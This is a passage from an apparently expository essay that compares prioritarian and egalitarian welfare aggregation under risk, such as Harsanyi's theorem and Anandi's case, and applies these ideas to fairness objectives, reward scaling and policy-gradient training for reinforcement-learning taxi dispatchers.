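Rabinowicz gives a similar example, with 10 each for sure against a coin toss between (16, 5) and (5, 16), and thinks prioritarians should accept the result. On his reading, the extra weight on low levels expresses a moral concern, not what is good for the person, so a prospect can be prudentially worse for everybody and still be morally better. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested to him that prioritarians should keep ex ante Pareto and give up state dominance. Rabinowicz finds this too radical, since it means calling a prospect better when it leads to a worse outcome in every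 state.

The Encyclopedia compares the three rules on these conditions and on a version of separability for risky choices. Under that version, the ranking does not depend on people whose levels the choice is certain not to affect.

| Rule | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Separability under risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of expected returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected sum of transforms | Yes | No | Yes |
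| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Yes | Only if everyone fares alike in each outcome | No |

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians can satisfy all these conditions by maximizing the expected total. They avoid the conflict over Carlie and Dave because (80, 20) and (50, 50) have the same total, so the sure option is worse on heads, on tails and in expectation.

John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that Rabinowicz presents in Broome's version. If the ranking of prospects for each person obeys expected utility theory, the overall ranking does too, and the overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto, then overall utility must be a sum of individual utilities. With the Bernoulli assumption, this becomes a weighted sum of well-being. Rabinowicz points out that utilitarianism also requires impartiality, because the other conditions allow one person's well-being to count twice as much as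 everyone else's.

Anyone who accepts Bernoulli and impartiality but rejects utilitarianism must therefore give up either ex ante Pareto or expected utility theory for the overall ranking. Utilitarians use the theorem as an argument against prioritarianism. The Encyclopedia replies that egalitarians and defenders of Gini welfare face the same choice, and that the conflict follows from any concern with distribution that satisfies Pigou–Dalton. This is a good reason not to single out prioritarians, but it doesn't make the problem any less serious. A company that trains its dispatcher on expected welfare may still end up with a policy that gives every driver a lower expected income than another policy would have.

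### The same disagreement in reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare and defend the choice with a case much like Carlie and Dave's. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. A second policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. Each user expects 0.5 under the first policy, so the Nash welfare of its expected returns is 0.5, and an agent that maximizes the welfare of expected returns chooses it. But the first policy's Nash welfare is 0 in every episode, so an agent that maximizes expected welfare chooses the second. Fan and colleagues don't want to call a policy fair when it treats people unfairly in every episode and evens out only on average.

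For a concave welfare function, high expected welfare is a stronger property than high welfare of expected returns, because Jensen's inequality implies that the first is never greater than the second. A policy with an expected Nash welfare of 0.49 therefore has a Nash welfare of expected returns of at least 0.49. The random policy shows that expected Nash welfare can also be far lower than the Nash welfare of expected returns.

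In this example, the agent would still choose the sure payment if it were only 0.001 each, because the geometric mean is 0 whenever someone gets nothing. That choice would reduce each user's expected return by 99.8 per cent. With α = 0.5, a case of (1, 0) is as good as 0.25 for everyone, so the agent would refuse any sure payment below 0.25. Someone who agrees with Fan and colleagues about the original example may still find the Nash objective too extreme.

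Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives a moral argument for transforming first. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and we don't know which is which. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the better-off man would give each of them an expected level of 50.5, against 50 for helping the worse-off man. Parfit would still help the worse-off man. It seems very plausible that we should never do what would actually be worse for everyone affected, but he thinks we can reject the same claim about what is worse for everyone in expectation. We know that helping the better-off man would actually be worse for whoever is at 10, and Parfit says that not knowing which man that is makes no moral difference.

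*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues for averaging first. It uses generalized Gini welfare and says that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that guaranteeing fair treatment requires maximizing the welfare of expected returns. Nonlinearity explains why the two orders give different results, but it doesn't show which is fairer.

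Ex ante Pareto and the question of who loses are better reasons to average first. Suppose only one of two drivers can get a trip worth 1. The dispatcher can always give it to the first driver, toss a coin for it, or replace it with smaller trips worth 0.49 to each driver. The table uses the equally distributed equivalent with α = 0.5.

| Policy | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|
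| The first driver always gets the trip | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin decides who gets the trip | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both drivers get 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Expected welfare doesn't distinguish between always favouring the same driver and tossing a coin, because one driver gets 1 and the other gets 0 either way, and anonymity makes it irrelevant which is which. Without the small trips, an agent with this objective could send every good trip to the first driver every night. Averaging first rules this out, because the second driver's expected return would be 0. But it also ranks the coin toss above the equal split, even though the toss leaves one driver or the other without income every night.

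According to the Encyclopedia, Parfit proposed a hybrid principle that includes both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism. A designer could try something similar by averaging the two columns, which gives 0.25 for favouritism, 0.375 for the coin toss and 0.49 for the equal split, so the coin toss now beats favouritism. But the hybrid can violate either condition. It prefers a sure 0.4 each to the coin toss, although both drivers expect more from the toss. It also prefers the coin toss to a sure 0.3 each, although (0.3, 0.3) has higher welfare than either outcome of the toss, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

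Averaging first also requires the agent to keep to its plan. Suppose the coin has landed and the first driver is due to get the trip. If the agent recalculates now, the first driver's expected return is 1 and the other's is 0, which scores 0.25, so the agent will switch to the equal split, which scores 0.49. It will do the same if the coin lands the other way, so each driver's expected return from the start is 0.49 rather than 0.5. An agent that recalculates after every event can therefore lose the advantage in expected returns that justified averaging first.

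The length of an episode can matter as much as the order. Suppose the dispatcher tosses a coin on each of 100 shifts, and the alternative is 0.49 each per shift. If every shift is its own episode, the coin tosses have an expected geometric mean of 0. If all 100 shifts form one undiscounted episode, each driver usually ends up with between 40 and 60. The expected geometric mean is then about 49.75, which is more than the 49 from the equal split. Luck evens out over a long episode, so the two orders give nearly the same result.

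This suggests choosing the period according to how long people can wait for their luck to change. A driver with savings can make up for a bad night later in the month, so a month's income is a reasonable return. Good luck next month is less useful to someone who has to pay the rent this week, and a patient who needs one operation may have no later episode to recover in. Fan and colleagues' argument is most convincing in cases like these.

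### Anandi's treatment

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to transforming first even when the choice affects only one person. In the Encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. Treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at a welfare level of 4 if she develops the severe impairment and 7 if she develops the slight one. Treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 if she develops the severe impairment and 10 if she develops the slight one.

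Her expected well-being is 5.5 with treatment for the severe impairment and 6 with treatment for the slight one, so prudence favours the second. If g is the square root, however, the expected transforms are

½√4 + ½√7 = 2.323 and ½√2 + ½√10 = 2.288,

and the expected sum favours treating the severe impairment. Nobody else is involved, so the choice raises no question of inequality or of whose claim is stronger. The two drivers in the first table are in a similar position when they both get 1 or both get 9, since there too the sum of logarithms refuses a gamble that is better for each person in expectation.

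Suppose instead that Anandi's two possible futures belong to different people. Bernard has the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala has the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. The expected sum favours treating Bernard exactly when it favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment, whatever transform it uses. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores an important difference, because a chance of a larger benefit can compensate Anandi for the risk of a smaller one, but a benefit to Chimwala cannot compensate Bernard.

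The objection doesn't affect the other two rules, because with one person both reduce to expected well-being. The Encyclopedia discusses several ways to defend the expected sum. One is to treat prioritarianism as a principle for resolving conflicts between people, so that it doesn't apply to Anandi. A designer who followed this suggestion would have to specify when a conflict exists. If the transform applied in full whenever two people's interests diverged even slightly, a trivial conflict could reverse a choice with large effects.

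Another defence is to accept the result. Suppose a child, Friedrich, would gain 5 units from some benefit whether his life goes well or badly. It seems more urgent for him to have the benefit if his life goes badly, even though the comparison involves no one else. Someone who agrees may also think it right to protect Anandi against the worse impairment.

Another answer, called factualism, is to judge a choice by the outcome it will actually have. On this view, Anandi should get treatment for whichever impairment she will in fact develop. This removes the conflict with prudence if we also judge prudence by actual outcomes, but it doesn't directly guide a doctor or a learning agent who has to choose before knowing the outcome.

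Parfit argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's position is unstable. They would help the worse-off man when Tom and Ted have opposite fates. If we remove Ted, leaving only Tom, who is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, the possible effects on Tom are the same as before. If Tom turns out to be at 10 and we have chosen the benefit he would have received at 80, he can make the same complaint in both cases. Parfit asks why the complaint should be justified in one case but not the other.

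According to Parfit, Otsuka answers that when Ted is present, Tom has a competing claim against someone better off. Parfit shows that Tom's own prospects are the same in both cases. His argument is less effective against someone who thinks the strength of a complaint can depend on what another person received instead, which is the point in dispute.

### Dropping the Bernoulli assumption

One can also deny that a prospect's value for Anandi equals her expected well-being. Perhaps a chance of losing some amount of well-being is worse for her than an equal chance of gaining that amount is good. If the square root describes how she should weigh her own risks, treating the severe impairment is better for her too, and morality no longer conflicts with prudence.

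The Encyclopedia shows that this works in general if the same transform expresses moral priority and describes how good risky prospects are for each person. The expected sum of transforms then satisfies ex ante Pareto and all the other conditions, while the utilitarian's expected total violates ex ante Pareto. If the two transforms differ, both rules violate it.

It is hard to explain why the same curve should describe both. Rabinowicz reports that Broome and Karsten Klint Jensen doubted that we can measure a person's well-being independently of how we rank risky prospects for that person. Without such a measure, it is unclear what it would mean for a gamble to be worse than its expected well-being. Broome later became more sympathetic to the distinction. Rabinowicz avoids the problem by keeping Bernoulli's hypothesis and rejecting ex ante Pareto. McCarthy (2012) goes further in *Risk-Free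 Approaches to the Priority View*, arguing that the priority view makes no sense until one says how it ranks risky prospects.

When returns are in dollars, the assumption is easier to drop. A driver may reasonably prefer a sure 4 to an even chance of 1 or 9, since the difference between 1 and 4 may determine whether the driver can pay the rent. If every driver weighs risks to income by the logarithm, maximizing the expected sum of logarithms never selects a policy that all of them would reject. A choice that appears to level down their prospects in dollars is then a form of insurance that each driver wants. A designer who relies on this argument needs evidence of how much risk the drivers would accept.

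### Robinson and Friday

The expected equally distributed equivalent may appeal as a compromise because it favours equal outcomes, as Fan and colleagues want, and never overrides prudence when only one person is involved. However, its ranking of two options can depend on the welfare of someone who is unaffected by the choice between them.

In Tom's case without Ted, helping Tom in the event that he is badly off leaves him at 20 or 80, for an expected level of 50. Helping him in the event that he is well off leaves him at 10 or 91, for an expected level of 50.5. With only one person, the equally distributed equivalent is that person's level, so the rule favours helping Tom when he is well off. The ranking reverses if we add a second person who will be at 50 whatever we do. If g is the square root, the expected equivalent is then about 48.7 if we help Tom when he is badly off and 47.6 if we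 help him when he is well off.

Rabinowicz illustrates this objection with Robinson Crusoe. As long as Robinson is alone, the rule lets him take a risk that is good for him in expectation. Once Friday arrives, the same risk can become morally worse, even if it makes no difference to Friday. Rabinowicz finds this implausible and concludes that prioritarians should use the expected sum of transforms, even though this separates morality from prudence.

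Rick reversed the choice between Able and Baker in the same way under generalized Gini welfare, even without risk. Nash welfare doesn't allow this reversal when returns are positive and outcomes are riskless, but maximizing its expected geometric mean under risk does. A company that operates in two unconnected cities can therefore train the cities' dispatchers separately if it maximizes the expected sum of logarithms, but generally not if it maximizes the expected geometric mean.

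Some egalitarians would welcome the reversal. In Parfit's version of the example, most other people are at 50. He says this would give egalitarians a reason to help Tom when he is badly off, since helping him reduces the inequality between Tom and everybody else. Those who think Rick's level should matter in the earlier case have no reason to object here.

### Interchangeable taxis

If the drivers are interchangeable and the designer averages first, the choice of welfare function hardly matters. Tu and colleagues proved that the agent then only has to maximize the platform's return plus the drivers' mean return, using a permutation-invariant policy, which swaps two drivers' chances whenever the drivers swap situations. The best such policy is also best for Gini welfare, the geometric mean and the minimum. The theorem requires that all drivers earn and move according to the same rules, and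 that the probability of any set of starting positions doesn't depend on which driver is in which position. The platform's rewards and later states must also be the same if drivers swap places.

The result depends on averaging first. The two users in Fan and colleagues' example are interchangeable, and the random policy treats them alike and has the higher mean. By the theorem, it scores higher than the sure payment on all of these measures, even the minimum, although one user gets nothing in each episode. Expected Nash welfare favors the sure payment instead.

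The theorem also simplifies training, because the agent only has to learn how many taxis should take each action. A separate step decides which taxis those are. Tu and colleagues tested this step in a simulation of four zones in Midtown Manhattan, based on New York taxi records, with fleets of 10 to 60 taxis. Using the same learned plan, they compared choosing taxis at random with always starting from the lowest-numbered ones. The mean return was similar, but Gini welfare was clearly lower with the fixed order.

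With random assignment and a separate price for each route, ten taxis had a mean return of 72.2 and a Gini welfare of 70.6. With 60 taxis, the figures were 45.9 and 44.2. In theory, random assignment makes all expected returns equal, so Gini welfare should equal the mean. The small gap probably comes from estimating those returns from a limited number of simulated episodes.

The test detects a kind of unfairness that expected welfare can miss. If the lowest-numbered taxis always get the best trips, incomes on any one shift may be no more unequal than under random assignment, but the same drivers earn least every time. The test does not measure how unequal incomes are within a shift. If half the drivers, chosen at random each shift, earned 20 and the other half earned 120, their expected returns would be the same as if everyone earned 70.

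Tu and colleagues tried a dispatcher that prioritizes the drivers who have earned least so far. In a larger simulation with 15 zones and 60 taxis, it scored about 260, against 421 for their learned policy. But its fixed price was much higher than the learned policy's average price, and it served fewer than half as many orders. The score also depended only on expected returns, so it didn't reward making incomes more equal within a shift. The comparison therefore doesn't show that helping the lowest earners in itself makes outcomes worse.

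Whenever several interchangeable taxis are idle in the same zone, the dispatcher could keep the learned prices and number of trips, and give the most valuable trips to the drivers who have earned least that night. Swapping trips between these taxis would leave the fleet's total unchanged. If ties were broken at random, every driver would still have the same expected return, and incomes within a shift would usually be closer together.

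This solution is harder to apply when drivers differ, for example when some start far from the busy zones or work shorter hours. Swapping their trips may lower the total, and shuffling their roles may be impossible. Tu and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest dividing participants into a few types. The designer would then have to decide how to balance welfare between the types as well as within each one.

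## What the reward numbers measure

The examples so far have concerned how to combine people's returns, taking each return as given. John Broome doubts that prioritarians can separate measuring well-being from combining it across people, because the priority they give to the worse off may depend on how they measure well-being. Designers face a similar problem, since they often choose both the reward scale and the welfare function.

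### Utilitarianism in other units

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection, which it traces to Broome, that prioritarianism may be only utilitarianism in different units, because any concave sum on one scale of well-being is a plain sum on another. For example, suppose a prioritarian measures two drivers' well-being as (4, 25) and adds the square roots to get 2 + 5 = 7. A utilitarian who measures the same two lives as (2, 5) and adds them also gets 7. If they measure everybody in these two ways, they will agree on every ranking.

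Matthew Adler replies that the two scales differ on how much people gain. On the prioritarian's scale, rising from 4 to 9 is a larger gain than rising from 0 to 4. On the utilitarian's scale, the first gain is 1 and the second is 2. At most one scale can be right, and an account of well-being should settle which, independently of the moral ranking anyone wants the measure to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* say that such a measure has to represent who is better off than whom and whose gain is larger, both within one life and between people.

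It is less clear where the measure would come from. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome suggests that one amount of well-being is greater than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two. If a middling outcome for sure is better for someone than an even chance of a better or a worse one, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, so perhaps it is larger. Broome concedes that this argument is weak by itself, because risk to well-being may simply be bad, but he thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. Under the theorem's conditions, the same numbers can be used to weigh one person's risks and to weigh different people's interests against each other, so it is natural to treat them as measures of well-being. Adding them up is then utilitarianism. Broome concludes that the dispute "comes down to a question about the measurement of wellbeing", and that prioritarians must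 supply a different measure.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this the "content problem". In *Antiprioritarianism* (2015), she says that prioritarians have increasingly responded by applying their transform to the numbers that describe choices under risk. Her *Primitivist prioritarianism* (2016) explores an alternative, which treats amounts of well-being as basic facts that don't derive from risky choices. Suppose Olga can have 16 units of well-being for sure or an even chance of 0 or 81. If the same square root describes both her prudence and moral priority, the gamble scores 4.5 and the sure option scores 4, so the gamble is better both for her and morally. Greaves thinks this may be the best position for people who cannot give up Pigou–Dalton, but she agrees with the objection that it differs from utilitarianism only in terminology.

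Adler's reply therefore works only if there are facts about the size of a gain that don't depend on how much the gain should count. Some cases suggest that there are. For example, it seems possible to know that two patients would each gain a year of healthy life before deciding whose year matters more.

### Rewards chosen for convenience

A designer who chose the reward scale to make training easier can't give Adler's reply. Mandal and Gan assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. This is convenient for their proofs but doesn't determine what a reward of 1 is worth to the person who receives it. Cousins observes that many machine-learning tasks come with losses to minimize and there is no "clearly neutral way to convert loss to utility".

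Suppose the rewards grow with the cube of well-being. An agent that adds up the square roots of returns is then adding up well-being raised to the power 1.5. This function is convex, so the objective reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle for well-being even though it satisfies the principle for returns. For example, well-being levels of (2, 8) score 25.5 and levels of (4, 6) score 22.7, so the agent prefers the more unequal outcome.

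Strong Pareto still holds here, because a person's return rises whenever that person's well-being does. This is true even if the curve relating return to well-being differs from person to person. Pigou–Dalton requires more information, because applying it means knowing who is worse off and whether one person's loss equals another's gain.

A company that rewards its agent in dollars is in a better position because a dollar has a fixed meaning apart from the objective. But the company can claim only to give priority to low earners. A measure of well-being would need more information. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) discusses measures that assign a comparable number to each combination of a person's attributes and preferences. For a driver, the attributes might include working hours and danger as well as pay.

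### Changes of scale that reverse a choice

A fixed payment to every driver can reverse a Nash ranking, and so can a constant that a designer adds to every return to avoid negative numbers. Nash welfare ranks (2, 5) above (1, 9) because their products are 10 and 9. Adding 10 to each return reverses the order, since the product for (12, 15) is 180 and the product for (11, 19) is 209.

Gini welfare with a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off driver and 1/3 on the better-off driver ranks returns of (1, 9) above (2, 5), by 3.67 to 3. Adding the same constant to both drivers' returns never changes a Gini ranking, but multiplying only the first driver's returns by 10 reverses this one. The outcomes become (10, 9) and (20, 5), which score 9.33 and 10. The first driver now appears better off, so the larger weight moves to the second.

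The table shows which changes can reverse a ranking if the objective's formula stays the same and returns stay where the formula applies.

| Objective | Add the same amount to everyone | Multiply everyone by the same positive number | Add an amount to one person only | Multiply one person only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | Safe | Safe | Safe | Can reverse |
| Nash welfare | Can reverse | Safe | Can reverse | Safe |
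| Alpha-fairness, α above 0 but not 1 | Can reverse | Safe | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Sum of exponential curves | Safe | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Generalized Gini welfare | Safe | Safe | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Mean minus a variance penalty | Safe | Can reverse | Can reverse | Can reverse |

Summing returns assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's, but it doesn't require knowing who is worse off. Gini welfare requires comparing both units and levels, because it ranks people by level before weighting their gains. Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person, and then only the ratios between that person's own returns matter. Other alpha-fair objectives need a meaningful zero and a common unit. A sum of exponential functions of the returns doesn't need a meaningful zero, but it does need comparable levels and a unit of known size.

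A positive multiplier or a fixed shift never turns a gain into a loss, so none of these changes makes a concave sum or Gini welfare violate strong Pareto, as long as returns stay within the range where the formula works. The variance penalty can start to violate it, because larger numbers can put a fixed coefficient above its safe limit.

The engineer might go further and standardize each driver's returns separately, subtracting that driver's average and dividing by that driver's standard deviation. Each driver's scale then has its own zero and unit. Nebel (2021) explains in *Utils and Shmutils* that the only rules that satisfy strong Pareto and keep their rankings under every such rescaling are serial dictatorships, in which one person's level decides, a second person's level breaks ties, and so on. Any objective that balances people's interests must therefore rely on some of the scales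 being right.

A safe entry in the table also doesn't show that a comparison is impossible. Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that someone can believe people's levels are comparable and still adopt a rule that makes the comparison irrelevant. For example, a company that maximizes Nash welfare may know which of its drivers earns less.

### Where zero lies

The zero point causes particular trouble for alpha-fairness, which needs non-negative returns. Setting zero at the lowest return that any available option gives anyone meets this requirement, but it lets an option nobody would choose change how the others rank. In an example from Nebel, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. With zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and α = 0.5 favours helping both. Now add a third option that makes both of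 them 100 units worse off. Zero moves down to that level, so the new option becomes (0, 0), the others become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and helping Bob alone scores higher. A learning agent that reset its zero to the worst return it had seen could likewise change its policy after one disastrous episode of exploration.

Applying the formula to negative returns can be worse. With α = 3, each driver contributes −1/(2u²), which a computer will calculate for a negative u without raising an error. A driver who loses 1 contributes −0.5 and one who loses 2 contributes −0.125, so the agent gains by deepening the loss, and strong Pareto fails completely. With α = 2/3, taking cube roots extends the formula to negative returns. The function then still rises with each return, but among people below zero it favours transfers from the worse-off to the better-off.

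No other concave curve solves the problem while keeping every ranking the same when all returns double. Nebel proves this with four people. By continuity, there is some loss a for one person that offsets a gain of 1 for another, so (1, −a, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If doubling never changes a ranking, then (2, −2a, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Transferring 1 from the first person to the third, and a from the fourth to the second, gives (1, −a, 1, −a). Both are Pigou–Dalton transfers, so this result must be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But it is also the original exchange made twice, once in each pair of people, so by separability and anonymity it must be as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), a contradiction.

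Nebel would give up the requirement about doubling. Multiplying every number by 100 can mean that the company has switched from dollars to cents, or that every driver earns 100 times as much. Only the first is a change of units. Nebel proposes applying the welfare function to quantities that include their unit, such as 50 dollars, rather than to bare numbers. A designer could then use an exponential curve that flattens substantially by 50 dollars, and convert that figure to 5,000 cents if the unit changes. The curve would work for losses as well as earnings, and it could treat a rich fleet differently from a poor one without depending on the unit.

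The choice of zero point also matters when a designer converts errors into benefits. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10 and 50 per cent for two groups, and another has 34 per cent for both. Alpha-fairness with α = 2, applied to the shares of correct decisions, ranks the second higher. If all the error rates were a tenth as high, it would rank the first higher. The root-mean-square error, which also penalizes large errors more heavily, ranks the second higher in both cases. Its zero point is zero errors, whereas that of alpha-fairness here is zero correct decisions. This is another reason to minimize a mean of the losses themselves, as Cousins recommends.

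### Clipping rewards and adding constants

Engineers sometimes clip rewards, replacing anything above a limit with the limit, so that a few large values don't dominate training. If the limit is 1 per step, a driver who receives 5 in the first of three steps and nothing after has a clipped return of 1, while one who receives 1 in every step has a clipped return of 3. The agent will therefore prefer paying every driver 1 three times to paying every driver 5 once. Every driver earns less that way, so the objective violates even weak Pareto for actual returns. It still has a much narrower guarantee, that it never falls when no driver's reward falls in any step.

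Clipping the whole return at the end of the episode does less damage. With a cap of 50, the score is the same whether someone has 50 or 60. Levelling down never raises the score, but weak Pareto can fail because everyone may gain above the cap without any change in welfare. A designer who thinks income above 50 matters very little could give it a small positive weight, which would preserve strong Pareto.

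Adding a constant to each step's reward is equivalent to the harmless shift in the table's first column only if everyone is active for the same number of steps. Suppose the designer adds 1 per step. The return of a three-step shift rises from 4 to 7, while the return of an eight-step shift rises from 2 to 10. The agent will then choose the longer shift, even though the driver earns less. Adding the constant once per episode avoids this problem, though it can still change how Nash welfare and other alpha-fair objectives rank outcomes.

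### Group averages

In some applications, each entry in the list describes a group instead of a person. In one of Cousins's examples, each entry is the average utility of a group's members. If the groups are fixed, strong Pareto still holds for individuals. When one person gains and nobody loses, the average for that person's group rises and no other average falls, so a Pareto-monotone function of the averages also rises.

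Nash welfare computed from group averages can violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. Two groups with returns of (1, 19) and (6, 6) have averages of 10 and 6, so the Nash welfare of the averages is 60. Moving 0.5 from the person at 1 to one of the people at 6 changes the averages to 9.75 and 6.25 and raises the product to 60.9. Welfare rises even though the transfer takes from the poorest person, because that person belongs to the richer group. Transfers within a group don't change the objective, so (1, 19) counts the same as (10, 10).

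Group size can also matter. If a group of 10 and a group of 1,000 have the same average return and count equally, an extra unit of return for someone in the small group adds 100 times as much to welfare as it would for someone in the large group. Weighting each group by its share of the population, as Cousins's framework allows, removes this difference.

The groups also have to stay fixed. Suppose the returns in two groups are (8, 12) and (6, 6), and someone moves the person at 8 into the second group. The averages rise from 10 and 6 to 12 and 6.67, although nobody's return has changed. An agent able to influence the classification could raise its score while making everyone slightly worse off.

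### What the returns leave out

Even an accurate record of pay can be a poor guide to well-being. Suppose a new schedule raises two drivers' returns, which record their pay, from (10, 10) to (11, 11) by giving them long night shifts, and fatigue lowers their well-being from (8, 8) to (6, 6). Every Pareto-monotone objective computed from the returns ranks the new schedule higher, so it violates even weak Pareto for well-being while satisfying strong Pareto for returns. If each driver's return always rose and fell with that driver's well-being, strong Pareto would hold for well-being too, even if the returns measured the size of the changes imprecisely.

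The agent may also affect people who have no entry in the list, such as passengers or pedestrians. If both drivers get 5 under either of two policies, the policies score the same even if one leaves a passenger at 8 and the other leaves the passenger at 2. If one driver gains even 0.01 from the policy that is worse for the passenger, that policy scores higher. For the whole population, including the people left out, the objective satisfies only weak Pareto. If everyone gains, the people on the list gain too, so the score rises. If only outsiders lose, the score stays the same. Levelling down outsiders therefore never improves the score, but nothing in the objective prevents it. Moral theories can also leave out some of those affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature on prioritarianism generally counts only human persons, and calls the exclusion of other animals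 problematic.

Whether a welfare function respects Pareto also depends on the period each return covers. Philosophers usually apply prioritarianism to lifetime well-being, whereas an agent may compute welfare after each step and add up the results. Suppose two drivers can either take turns with the good trips, earning (9, 1) in the first step and (1, 9) in the second, or split the earnings evenly, at (4.5, 4.5) in both steps. Each driver earns 10 in total by taking turns, rather than 9 with an even split. But if the agent sums the square roots of the drivers' earnings at each step, taking turns scores 8 and the even split scores 8.49, so it chooses the policy that leaves both drivers worse off. The objective therefore violates weak Pareto for total returns, although it still satisfies strong Pareto for the full list of each person's reward at each step.

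Computing welfare once per shift leaves the same problem across shifts. If the two steps were two nights, an agent that maximizes each night's welfare separately would make the same choice. Like an agent that considers only future rewards, it ignores past earnings, so it can also help the driver who has already earned more. If the drivers have already earned 100 and 40, changing tonight's returns from (1, 3) to (2, 2) raises a concave sum but widens the overall gap from 58 to 60. Strong Pareto for lifetime earnings still holds for this single choice, as long as tonight's schedule doesn't affect what the drivers earn later.

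Lifetime totals assume that the good in different parts of a life can be added up. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) examines what would justify this addition. We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end, and one proposal is that joining segments of a life could play the same role for well-being. Income can be added without this problem, but discounting can still make a driver's return differ from what the driver earns. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 4 now counts for more than a payment of 4.2 one step later. If the drivers don't mind the wait, an agent that pays them all 4 now leaves them all worse off than if it had paid them 4.2 a step later.

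## What happens when agents are trained on these objectives

After a designer chooses what the returns measure and how to combine them, the agent still has to find a policy that scores well. The policy it learns depends on the marginal weights applied during training and on whether the training method credits each action with its later effects.

### Each person's gradient times that person's weight

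A neural-network policy has many adjustable parameters. For each driver i, a policy-gradient method can estimate ∇Jᵢ, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the driver's expected return Jᵢ fastest. If the designer averages each driver's return first and then computes welfare, the direction that raises welfare fastest is

∇W = w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂ + … + wₙ∇Jₙ,

where wᵢ is driver i's marginal weight at the current expected returns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, applied this formula to generalized Gini welfare. Their program estimates everyone's expected return, sorts the people by it, and gives the largest weight to the gradient of the person at the bottom. The rest of the training method stays the same.

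The table shows the weights for three drivers who expect returns of 1, 4 and 10. Within a row, only the signs and the ratios matter.

| Objective | Driver at 1 | Driver at 4 | Driver at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gini welfare, weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mean minus 0.2 × variance | 0.87 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

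Suppose only the third driver can reach a late trip worth 3. The policy currently serves it half the time, which contributes 1.5 to that driver's return of 10. Serving it more often raises that return without lowering the others. If the weight on the third driver's return is positive, training raises the probability of serving the trip until the dispatcher always serves it, and the returns become (1, 4, 11.5). Under the variance penalty the weight is negative, and training lowers the probability to zero, because even a return of 8.5 is far enough above the mean to keep the weight negative. The returns end at (1, 4, 8.5), so the passenger isn't served and the other two drivers gain nothing.

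The weights depend on estimated returns, so if the agent overestimates the poorest driver's return, the wrong driver may get priority for a while. Under a variance penalty, an estimation error can also make a weight negative, because the weight's sign depends on the driver's estimated distance from the mean. This cannot happen under Gini welfare or alpha-fairness as long as the formula applies to the estimated returns.

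### Why the usual recursion fails

Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman recursion, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. This works when the objective is total reward, because past rewards add the same amount to every continuation. But when the designer computes welfare before averaging, past rewards can change which continuation is best.

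*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one decision left. One action adds (1, 0) to two people's returns and the other adds (0, 1). If they already have (10, 2), the second action gives higher Gini welfare, 16 against 15, with a weight of 2 on the lower return and 1 on the higher. If they have (2, 10), the first action is better. The environment is in the same state in both cases, so a table with one best action per state can't be right for both.

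The remedy is to add the list of accumulated returns, R, to the state. The agent then receives as its reward the change in welfare at each step,

W(R + r) − W(R).

Over an episode, these changes in welfare add up to the final welfare minus the initial welfare. Suppose Gini weights put 2/3 on the worse-off of two drivers and 1/3 on the better-off. Giving one driver a trip worth 1 then raises welfare from 0 to 1/3. A second such trip raises it to 1 if it goes to the other driver, but only to 2/3 if it goes to the same one. The usual recursion works again because the state now contains everything that affects the choice. With discounting, the agent also has to keep track of the current discount.

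This construction maximizes expected welfare, but the paper presents it as a way to maximize the welfare of expected returns, the objective the paper defends. The two can differ when outcomes are random, as they do when a coin flip decides which of two drivers gets a trip.

The recursion also fails for the welfare of expected returns, because a plan that is best at the start may not look best later, but the remedy is different. Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state, provided it can randomize. A policy-gradient method can search for such a policy without remembering past rewards. In their 2026 paper on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues argue that remembering accumulated rewards improves fairness, but they prove only that policies with memory do at least as well as those without. For the welfare of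 expected returns, the 2020 proof implies that the two kinds do equally well if policies without memory may randomize. Memory becomes useful when policies cannot randomize, or when the designer wants each episode to be fair. For example, a dispatcher without memory can share two identical trips between two drivers by tossing a coin for each trip, but it would have to remember who got the first trip to guarantee that each driver gets one.

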